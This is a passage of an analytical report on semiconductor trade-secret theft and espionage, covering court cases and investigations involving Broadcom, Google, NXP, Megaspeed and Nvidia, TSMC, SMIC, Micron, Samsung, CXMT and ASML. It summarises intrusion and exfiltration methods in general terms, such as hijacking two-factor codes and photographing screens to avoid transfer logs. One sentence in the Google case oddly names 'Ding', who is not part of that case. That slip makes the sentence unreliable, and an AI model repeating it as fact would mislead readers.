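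Prosecutors have an easier task when the thief has a state customer in mind from the start. Xu Jiaqiang pleaded guilty to stealing a former employer's source code to benefit China's National Health and Family Planning Commission and was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*. State ownership of the accused company does not guarantee a conviction. In July 2026 the department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group after fifteen years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). A judge had already acquitted the state-owned memory maker Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury.

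### Broadcom's network chips and Google's phone processor

The Broadcom case was simpler, because the engineer took the files with him when he changed jobs. Peter Kisang Kim left Broadcom in July 2020 after more than twenty years there, and within two weeks he was a director of chip verification at a Chinese start-up that wanted to sell networking chips in China. In November 2021 prosecutors charged him with 18 counts of trade secret theft over files on Broadcom's Trident family of chips, which direct traffic between the servers in a data centre. The files included design specifications, test plans and material from the environment Broadcom's engineers used to check the chips. A verification team could use such files directly, since they show which faults an experienced rival thought worth testing for.

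Kim pleaded guilty to three counts in 2022 and received eight months in prison. His plea establishes that he stole the files in those counts. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage. The public case identified a private employer as the likely beneficiary and did not identify any government involvement.

In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three San Jose engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. The sisters had worked at Google and Khosravi at another chip company. The alleged secrets concerned processor security and cryptography, and included material on Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Tensor is separate from the similarly named TPU, so the case has much less to do with AI accelerators than some headlines implied.

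According to the charges, the three moved hundreds of files through a messaging service to their own devices and to work devices at other companies. Google detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023 and withdrew her access. She then signed a statement that she had not shared the company's confidential information, and Ding signed a similar statement four months later. Prosecutors allege that the couple began to photograph computer screens, which leaves no record of a file transfer. On the night before a trip to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about two dozen pictures of Khosravi's work screen, and a device linked to her opened them while she was in Iran.

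These are all allegations. Proving them in court would establish that someone viewed company secrets in Iran, but not that anyone delivered them to the Iranian government. The charges do not include economic espionage.

### Hackers in the chip industry

NXP, a Dutch company, makes chips for cars, phones and payment cards. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the hacking group Chimera had been inside its network from late 2017 until early 2020. The intruders apparently started with employees' account details from older leaks at other companies. They guessed passwords until some worked, and got past the second login step by changing the phone numbers that received the codes. Every few weeks they looked for new material, packed it into encrypted archives and uploaded it to ordinary cloud storage services.

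Investigators discovered the intrusion at NXP while examining a 2019 hack of the Dutch airline Transavia, where they found traffic to and from NXP. NXP acknowledged that it had lost intellectual property, and NRC reported that the stolen files included chip designs. NXP said it had suffered no material damage and reportedly thought the data too complex for anyone to copy its products easily. No public inventory shows which designs were taken or how complete they were.

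In January 2021, the Dutch security company Fox-IT and its parent, NCC Group, published a technical analysis of several intrusions they had investigated at semiconductor and airline companies, which they did not name. They had found the same servers and methods in different networks, and concluded with "moderate confidence" that one group had carried out the intrusions and that it served Chinese interests. Analysts use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that fits the evidence but could still be wrong. The group's interest in airline passengers as well as chip designs fits an intelligence service better than a commercial rival, because a chip company has little use for passenger lists.

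The group's name comes from the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, which in 2020 described a campaign against Taiwan's chip industry. It said hackers had entered at least seven chip companies over about two years, seeking source code, software development kits and chip designs. Many of the victims were in or near Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The hackers disguised Cobalt Strike, the intrusion tool that also turned up with Nvidia's stolen signature, as a Google Chrome update. They then installed a program on the login server that let them into any account with their own password. The real passwords still worked, so employees noticed nothing.

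Some of CyCraft's reasons for suspecting China are stronger than others. The hackers worked long office hours in Beijing's time zone, but Taiwan and Singapore share that zone. They wrote their notes in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not, though a careful impostor could do the same. They also took mainland public holidays off, a pattern that is harder to fake over many months. Together, these clues make a group based in mainland China by far the most likely explanation, but they do not show who employed the group.

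The victims stayed anonymous, so the only account of the losses is CyCraft's. CyCraft had seen inside some of these networks, so its evidence is far better than a gang's announcement on a leak site. But it also sells protection against such attacks, and no chip company has publicly confirmed what the group took.

Proofpoint, an American email-security company, reported in July 2025 that three groups it considers China-aligned had sent deceptive emails between March and June to Taiwanese companies that design, make, package or test chips, and to their suppliers. One group wrote to recruiters from hijacked university accounts, posing as job-seeking graduates. Another posed as an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who follow the Taiwanese chip industry. The third sent false security warnings that led to a copied login page. Proofpoint told Reuters that about 15 to 20 organisations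 had received such emails, and Reuters could not establish whether any attempt had succeeded.

So nobody has shown that these campaigns took any chip files. Proofpoint gave all three groups provisional labels, which it uses for activity it cannot match with a known group. The jobseekers' emails sometimes delivered a custom program that an established Chinese group had used before, but Proofpoint saw enough differences in method to treat the two groups as separate. Some of the targets were analysts, who have no RTL but may know which companies are expanding their factories and which are short of orders. A state planning its own industry would want to know both.

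### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia accelerators and rents out their use. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Separately, US officials have accused its former executive Alice Huang, also called Huang Le, of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. Diverting chips does not require access to confidential files or secrets learned from an executive, so each suspicion needs its own evidence.

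The chip allegation is better documented. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state investors. Within a year it had committed to about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. Its filings show that assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 and revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). These figures are consistent with a very large recent purchase of chips, but they do not show where the chips are.

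In September 2024 an American export-control official inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. The equipment was unopened, so officials worried that someone might ship it elsewhere after they left. They suspected that other chips had already reached China but had no conclusive evidence. The unopened boxes could also mean that the data centre was still being built.

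In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it does not sell to. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight more months, and that the chips then went to China. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. Both accounts could be true, because the recipient could have sent the chips on to China after a permitted delivery to Malaysia. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, relied on press reports when she said that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly" appearing in a data centre project in Shanghai. Nobody has published serial numbers that would connect chips in Shanghai with Megaspeed's purchases.

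Ownership also matters because American licensing rules depend on a company's ultimate parent. The research group C4ADS found that Alice Huang became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*. Filings now list Swiftdata, a Singapore company, as sole owner and a Singapore citizen as director. Press accounts say Huang stepped down as managing director in 2023, but American officials interviewed her in June 2025 as the person running the company. Megaspeed says she has held no post there since 2025.

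Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no illegal transfers, according to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*. Jensen Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. He conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

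Much less evidence is available about company secrets. Jensen Huang testified that the relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026 and that he had not volunteered it to Nvidia's board. He said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. That answer relies on his memory of private conversations. Nvidia said, while its board's investigation was still open, that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets.

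The other known fact is that Alice Huang asked Nvidia for a job. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that she had asked to handle its government relations in China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Jensen Huang confirmed the next day that she had sought a position. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*, he recalls her saying that Nvidia's standing in China "really needed to be enhanced". Both a well-connected businesswoman and an agent might ask for such a job, so the request does not help to tell them apart.

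No public document or witness shows that an Nvidia file reached her. If she learned anything from a chief executive, it was more likely product plans, prices or the allocation of scarce chips than RTL or layouts, which people do not pass on in conversation. Such information could be valuable to a Chinese chip designer, but sharing it in conversation would leave no transfer log of the kind used to convict Ding. Beijing has dismissed the claim that she was a Chinese spy. Reuters could not reach her for comment, and no court has examined the accusation.

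By early December 2026 several bodies were looking at parts of the affair, and none had publicly charged Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

| Inquiry | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice and Commerce Departments | Whether Megaspeed broke export law | Criminal investigation, which the departments confirmed in November; the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, says that it also covers Alice Huang |
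| Singapore police | Suspected breaches of Singapore law by Megaspeed | Continuing; the government denies having investigated Alice Huang's alleged intelligence links |
| Nvidia's independent directors | Whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Jensen Huang | Continuing |
| US Congress | Chip exports, Nvidia's compliance and the relationship | House interviews and a Senate hearing held; Nvidia's directors may receive subpoenas |
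| California's attorney general | Nvidia's chip exports and its disclosures to shareholders | Open |

Singapore has also charged Li Ming, a Chinese associate of Alice Huang, with making false statements to the server maker Super Micro about the buyer and destination of equipment. The Wall Street Journal has reported that he helped to run Megaspeed, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*, but the charges do not mention Megaspeed or involve company secrets.

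The directors' inquiry is the most likely to find out whether any Nvidia secrets leaked, since the directors can order a search of the company's messages and access logs. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 23 November, before the inquiry had finished. According to IBTimes UK's *'I'm Going to Be a Better CEO'* (2026), the directors had heard from senior US officials and were confident that his return posed no national security risk. But they have not yet published any finding about what he told Alice Huang.

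## Assessing thefts of manufacturing know-how

A rival that could reproduce a stolen process recipe would improve its entire output, because the recipe describes how a factory makes every chip on a given process, whereas a stolen chip design describes one product. But a competent team can move a design's RTL to another foundry, while recipes are much harder to move because their settings suit particular machines.

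### What a recipe contains

Most of the hundreds of steps in a recipe deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the material the pattern leaves uncovered, heat the wafer or clean it. The settings for an etching step include the gas mixture, chamber pressure, electrical power, wafer temperature and duration.

A stolen recipe might call for 60 seconds of etching to remove a film 100 nanometres thick. If the thief's machine etches 10 percent more slowly, it leaves 10 nanometres of film behind, which may block an electrical contact and ruin the chip. Etching for longer may damage the layer underneath, so the thief's engineers have to run test wafers to find a new balance, and the change may upset the steps that follow. Intel faces this problem even between its own factories, where it owns every document and can send its own engineers to help. Under a policy called Copy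 Exactly, its new factories use the same machines and settings as the plant that developed the process.

Factories record their know-how at several levels of detail. The process flow lists the steps in order, with the type of machine and the target result for each. The machine settings are usually in separate files, and other records describe the experiments that led to those settings, including the ones that failed. A rival can learn from the flow what to aim for. The settings save it a lot of testing if its machines are similar. Records of failed experiments are useful even to a factory with different machines, because they show which approaches to avoid.

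Once the standing of a claim is clear, an assessor needs to know:

- which steps the documents cover, since the settings for a difficult etch are worth far more than those for a routine clean
- whether the receiver owns similar machines or can buy them
- whether people who had run those steps moved with the documents
- what the receiver's later products showed, and how soon they appeared

Evidence from finished chips is easy to misread. A laboratory can cut open a chip and measure its layers, but the gases and temperatures that produced them leave few traces. If two companies' chips look alike, one company may have used the other's recipe, but it may also have lawfully measured the other's chip, or both may have bought the same machines from the same suppliers.

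### TSMC and SMIC, 2003 to 2009

Richard Chang, a veteran of the American and Taiwanese chip industries, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 and staffed it partly with engineers from TSMC. In December 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in California, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring confidential documents, including the flow for a 180-nanometre process.

SMIC settled in January 2005 and agreed to pay $175 million over six years. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using its secrets. In November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misappropriated nearly all of the secrets in dispute, so the theft counts as proved in court, though only to the civil standard. The companies settled again within days, before the jury had set any damages. SMIC promised TSMC another $200 million and about 10 percent of its own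 shares, partly as warrants (rights to buy shares later), and Chang resigned.

SMIC was well placed to use what it received because it had people who had worked in TSMC's factories and could buy machines from the same American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. It became China's largest foundry but did not catch up with TSMC. It began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015 and 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, in both cases about four years after TSMC's comparable process. A recipe for one generation helps much less with the next, which needs new machines and materials. The jury did not have to decide how much time SMIC had saved, so the verdict does not measure the effect of the theft.

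### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The American memory maker Micron lost files that were later used in work for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. The files concerned DRAM, the main working memory of computers and the chips that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Jinhua was building a DRAM plant and paid UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop the technology. UMC made logic chips and had never made DRAM.

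The US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft* summarises the facts UMC admitted. UMC hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. One, Stephen Chen, became a senior vice president and negotiated the agreement with Jinhua. The other two, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, brought Micron's confidential information with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron files on Ho's computer, Chen approved two off-network laptops so that staff could read the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules for the new memory.

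A new team normally works out its design rules by making and testing wafers, so even one file from an experienced manufacturer could save it much trial and error. This is one of the few cases where the receiving factory's owner has admitted what its staff did with a stolen file.

UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. It stressed that it had admitted a single count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, and that prosecutors had dropped the allegations of conspiracy to commit economic espionage and to steal several secrets. A court in Taichung, Taiwan, had already sentenced three UMC employees to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison and fined the company NT$100 million, according to Wccftech's *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Finds Vindication*. An appeal court later cut the company's fine to NT$20 million.

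Jinhua fought its charges, and Judge Maxine Chesney found it not guilty in February 2024, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. Bloomberg reports that she concluded prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Her verdict does not contradict UMC's plea, which admitted UMC's own conduct and did not bind Jinhua, its customer. Micron had settled its own dispute with Jinhua two months earlier, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

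Jinhua's acquittal came too late to affect its plans much. More than five years earlier, in October 2018, the US Commerce Department had put Jinhua on its list of companies that cannot buy American components, software or technology without a licence. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from its $6 billion plant, UMC suspended the joint work, and Jinhua's plan for mass production collapsed within months. Whatever Jinhua had obtained from Micron through UMC, it could not run a factory without foreign machines and the people who serviced them.

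### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

The largest current cases concern ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker founded in Hefei in 2016. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, Korean prosecutors charged ten people connected with Samsung, SK hynix or their partner companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?* They used the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects trade secrets of any kind, and the Industrial Technology Protection Act, which covers technologies the government has designated as important and sets a minimum prison term of three years for taking a "national core technology" abroad.

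Prosecutors say that CXMT hired a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim to lead its development work, and that he then recruited engineers who knew Samsung's 18-nanometre-class DRAM. The recruiters allegedly used shell companies, moved between offices, and agreed that anyone facing arrest or a travel ban would warn the others by sending four heart emojis.

Leaked court documents describe a timetable called Project Hefei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, which draws on the Korean outlet NoCut News, reports that CXMT planned to obtain Samsung's Process Recipe Plan by September 2016 and the engineers by October, finish research and development in July 2017, and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018. This is the prosecutors' account, and no court is known to have endorsed it.

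The Process Recipe Plan covers about 600 steps, with data on equipment, consumable materials and production methods. A researcher surnamed Jeon copied it by hand into 12 pages of a notebook before he left for CXMT. That is about 50 steps to a page, so he can hardly have written more than a line for most of them, and his notes were probably closer to a process flow than to a full set of machine settings. CXMT would still have learned from them which machines to buy and in what order to use them. Copying by hand, like photographing a screen, leaves no transfer log.

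Korean courts have convicted both men. Kim received seven years in prison in February 2025 and six on appeal, before the Supreme Court ordered a retrial. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 significantly widened criminal liability in industrial espionage cases. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years. Kim's final sentence, which the High Court imposed at the retrial in April, is six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won.

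Jeon received a seven-year prison sentence the day before. The court held that the leaked data were a national core technology and that he had conspired in the leak, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Yonhap, citing prosecutors, reported that CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) over six years. He is appealing.

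These verdicts are against individuals, and the courts did not rule on what CXMT's managers knew. The strongest claim about them comes from Jeon, who testified that the chief executive and the chief technology officer had meant to steal Samsung's process before the company even had a laboratory or equipment. He was in a position to know, but he was also appealing against a long sentence, which gave him a reason to blame his former employer.

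Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.2 billion) over five years developing the process. CXMT did not save that amount, because it still had to build a factory, buy the machines and get every step to work on them. The figure is therefore not a measure of the theft, though reports often present it as one.

### SK hynix, Huawei and high-bandwidth memory

Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained SK hynix's process through a supplier that employed several former SK hynix staff. CXMT allegedly offered the supplier orders for expensive equipment in return for detailed information. A new factory with a large budget can tempt equipment makers to share what they know about their other customers.

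Two other Korean cases involve Huawei. In 2024 a court convicted a Chinese former employee of SK hynix who had printed thousands of pages of technical documents shortly before she joined Huawei. In May 2025 prosecutors charged a former employee of SK hynix's Chinese operation with taking about 11,000 photographs of confidential material while he was seeking a job at Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. Some of the images reportedly concerned hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly through their copper contacts that memory makers want to use in future generations of HBM. Neither case shows that Huawei used the material in a product.

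Korean authorities say that the leaks to CXMT helped China start developing HBM. This is plausible, because a company must be able to make advanced DRAM before it can stack it, but stacking requires further steps that an 18-nanometre DRAM recipe does not include. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT was reportedly making trial quantities of HBM3E. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who manufactures it.

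In 2023 Korean prosecutors accused another former Samsung executive of a larger plan to use stolen blueprints to build a copy of an entire memory factory in China. He denied it. Factory drawings cover details such as clean rooms and machine placement. They would help a builder avoid vibration and contamination, but engineers could not learn from them how to run the process.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre documents and Tokyo Electron

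A theft from TSMC between 2023 and 2025 had a different kind of receiver, a company that makes chipmaking machines. Chen Li-ming worked on yield at a TSMC factory before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron is a Japanese company that sells etching machines and other equipment to TSMC.

Chen used his friendships with former colleagues to obtain more than ten documents. 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) reports that he met them in restaurants and private homes, where they logged in to TSMC's database remotely and he photographed the screen with his phone. The documents included information on the etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced, according to Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*. Another engineer was the source of material on processes below 14 nanometres and on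 the gases, chemicals and equipment they need.

An internal investigation at TSMC found irregularities, which the company reported to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors used Taiwan's National Security Act, which since 2022 has treated certain technologies as matters of national security. These include chip manufacturing more advanced than 14 nanometres. Prosecutors described this as the first case to involve such a technology, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdicts on 27 April 2026.

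| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit; collected the documents | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer; source of the material on processes below 14 nanometres | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer; gave Chen Li-ming access to documents | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer; gave Chen Li-ming access to documents | 2 years |
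| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron employee; admitted destroying evidence | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit | Chen Li-ming's employer | Fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million), of which NT$100 million goes to TSMC |

Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, as 謝 (2026) reports in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*. Wu and Ko had not appealed.

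The court found that Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to supply TSMC. The judge said his main motive was to "improve his personal work performance" (Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026)). A machine maker that knows what its customer's process requires can adjust its equipment before the customer tests it. Public accounts of the case do not identify any order that Tokyo Electron won in this way.

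Tokyo Electron's statements need the same careful reading as those of a hacked company. In August 2025 it said an internal investigation had not confirmed any leak of the relevant information, but investigators later found TSMC material in its Taiwanese unit's cloud storage. After the verdict, the company emphasised that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found organisational involvement. That could be true even if one employee had put TSMC's secrets on its servers.

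Nobody has shown that any of this material reached China. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager on 20 July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents for China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military, and connects it to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials. These accusations have not yet been proven.

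### Thefts from ASML

Lithography machines print the patterns for each layer of a chip onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). EUV has a much shorter wavelength than the deep ultraviolet light (DUV) used in older machines, so it prints finer features in a single exposure. An EUV machine costs roughly $250 million. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

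The best-known theft from ASML involved software. In 2014, former employees of Brion, ASML's Californian subsidiary, set up a rival called XTAL. Brion makes the software that foundries use to correct chip layouts before making masks. A California jury found in 2018 that XTAL had misappropriated ASML's trade secrets, and ASML won a judgment of $845 million in 2019. It is unlikely to collect most of it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), citing court documents, reports that the former ASML engineer in the case filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

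In 2019 ASML objected when a Dutch newspaper presented the theft as Chinese espionage, and said the employees had acted to enrich themselves. The court documents point to government support for the engineer's later business, but that does not show that the government ordered the theft. The practical result for a state programme may be similar, since it gains someone who has worked on the software for years.

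ASML disclosed another case in early 2023, when it said that a former employee in China had misappropriated data about its technology. It did not expect a material effect on its business but warned that the incident might have broken export rules. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and NXP to three years in prison for sharing sensitive chip information with a contact in Russia. Neither case seems to have involved enough information to build an advanced machine. But the chip industries of China and Russia are both under export controls, so even partial manuals for older equipment could have been useful there.

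### The Chinese EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Its two main sources, both anonymous, said that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered ASML's machines and that the team finished the prototype in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. Chinese ministries and Huawei, which reportedly co-ordinates the project, did not respond to questions. No outside expert has publicly inspected the machine, so the account remains "claimed" by people with knowledge of the project.

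Reuters mostly describes recruitment and reverse engineering. Some recruits were recently retired ASML engineers born in China. One received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. A government drive that began in 2019 offered specialists abroad bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand and sometimes used chains of companies to hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while cameras filmed their desks.

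ASML's contracts require former employees to keep its secrets. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the engineers in the project. Its sources thought the copying would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Their knowledge may have included trade secrets, but no one has publicly identified an ASML document as the basis of the machine.

Accounts differ on how well the prototype works. Jacobs, relying on Tom's Hardware, calls it a nonfunctional patchwork of salvaged components in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*. Reuters' sources said it was crude but good enough for testing. By both accounts, it has not made a chip.

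A production machine needs more than a working light source:

- Its mirrors must be almost perfectly smooth, and Germany's Carl Zeiss makes the only ones good enough for ASML. Reuters' sources blamed the difficulty of obtaining such optics for much of the prototype's lag.
- The light must be strong and steady enough to expose wafers quickly for months.
- The masks, the thin films that protect them and the light-sensitive coatings must all suit EUV light.
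- Engineers must control stray particles and the hydrogen inside the machine, which takes decades of experience, according to Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University whom The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype light source that it said produced more than 15 watts of EUV light, against roughly 500 watts for commercial machines (ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*). The power available limits how fast a machine can expose wafers. If a 500-watt machine exposed 200 wafers an hour and nothing else limited its speed, a 15-watt machine would expose 6. The comparable power may be lower still, because the company seems to have measured the light where it starts, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected it, according to Tom's Hardware's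 *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao did not switch the source on at the exhibition, so the only figures are the company's own. The project is separate from the Shenzhen machine, for which nobody has published a power figure.

ASML's history gives a rough timetable. It completed its first working EUV prototype in 2001. Light sources delivering up to 11 watts were working in its test machines in 2012, and ASML says the technology produced its first commercial chips seven years later, in 2019. China should be able to go faster because it knows that the technology works and can study parts of finished machines. But it lacks access to many of ASML's specialist suppliers and must develop replacements at the same time.

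The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Ahn doubts that China will have a machine for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. These dates refer to different achievements, since a laboratory could make a few working chips in 2030 and still be years away from running thousands of wafers a day at a tolerable cost.

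### How far theft explains CXMT's and SMIC's progress

The convictions are strong evidence that CXMT received Samsung's material. The best evidence that the documents mattered is the prosecutors' account of events in 2016, when CXMT's engineers reportedly first tried to reproduce Samsung's process from collective memory and found that this was not enough. If so, the Process Recipe Plan gave them something that hiring alone had not.

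A detailed outline and experienced Samsung staff were not enough for CXMT to reach mass production quickly. It began mass-producing its first 10-nanometre-class DRAM, a category that includes 18-nanometre chips, in 2023, seven years after the company began and five years after the target in the alleged plan. Samsung had taken five years to develop its process, but CXMT started without a factory, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much time CXMT saved.

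CXMT also had lawful sources of know-how. It bought a large archive of technical documents from the remains of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and it licensed patents from foreign companies. It gained more knowledge by buying machines, which suppliers normally deliver with basic settings and engineers to install them. The city of Hefei paid for much of this. In 2017 its investment company agreed to provide about four-fifths of the 18 billion yuan for the first stage of the project, and the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice was to supply the rest.

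CXMT's growth since then depends mainly on money and machines. *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that the company had capacity for 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and was making 720,000 a quarter, or 240,000 a month, by the end of 2025. It cites Citrini Research's view that access to advanced equipment has replaced funding as the main constraint. A manufacturing recipe can raise the share of good chips, but the machines limit how many wafers CXMT can process. The world shortage of memory has also helped. CXMT had a gross margin of nearly 85 percent on its main business in the first half of 2026, so it can afford manufacturing methods that would ruin a company in a normal market.

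One such method is quadruple patterning, which repeats several manufacturing steps to print features finer than a DUV machine can print in one exposure. CXMT uses it for the fifth-generation process it announced in September 2026, which has a spacing of 11.95 nanometres in the part of the chip that stores data. The company attributes the process to computer simulation and joint work with Chinese equipment makers, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026). A company accused of theft has good reason to say this, but an 18-nanometre recipe from 2016 could not have specified such a process. The theft would have contributed indirectly, through engineers who learned on the earlier generation.

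Theft explains less of SMIC's recent progress than of its early progress. The 2009 verdict concerned technology that was old by the time SMIC reached 14 nanometres. SMIC advanced fastest after Liang Mong-song joined in 2017. He had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung. In 2020 he wrote a resignation letter, though he did not end up leaving, which said his team had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years. He was in a dispute with SMIC's board at the time, but the company did make 7-nanometre chips soon afterwards. It could do so partly because it already owned DUV machines from ASML and Chinese state funds had put billions of dollars into its factories. Jacobs writes that SMIC has reportedly also upgraded older machines with second-hand modules.

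Suspicion of copying persists. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC and said its manufacturing process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. The resemblance could come from stolen documents, Liang's experience at TSMC, lawful analysis of TSMC's chips or some combination of these. No court has examined the question. Hiring is particularly hard to distinguish from theft when a new employee brings both skill and memorised details.

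Fujian Jinhua and CXMT are both state-backed DRAM companies that began in 2016, and court records link each to technology from an established rival. The United States cut Jinhua off from American equipment in 2018, before it could start mass production. CXMT could keep buying many foreign machines for years and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by revenue. The comparison suggests that access to machines made more difference than the stolen know-how, though differences in the companies' managers, budgets and partners may also have contributed.

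## Estimating what a state programme gains from stolen designs

A chip designer with a stolen design still needs a factory, memory and software, just as Fujian Jinhua still needed machines to use what it had obtained from Micron. A state chip programme's gain therefore depends on what it lacked when the files arrived. If it already had capable designers but too little memory, the files might save the designers some work without increasing the number of accelerators the programme produces.

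### Four steps

1. Find what currently limits the programme. The candidates are design skill, software, wafers, yield, HBM and manufacturing tools. A useful test is to imagine that the programme had a tenth more of one of these tomorrow, and to ask whether it would then ship more accelerators, or better ones.
2. Ask whether the stolen file relaxes that limit. It is simplest to assume at first that the file is complete and that the engineers understand it. If a perfect copy would not help, a partial one will not either.
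3. Estimate the gain in months or chips. Saved months count only if the saved work was holding up the product.
4. Subtract the cost of adapting the material to the programme's own factory, suppliers and software.

A rough formula shows where each kind of file can act:

computing power = accelerators finished × performance of each × share of that performance the software achieves

The scarcest part determines the first term. A programme with enough good dies for 1,000 accelerators but enough memory for only 400 can finish 400. Design files mainly affect the second term and software the third, but neither supplies wafers or memory.

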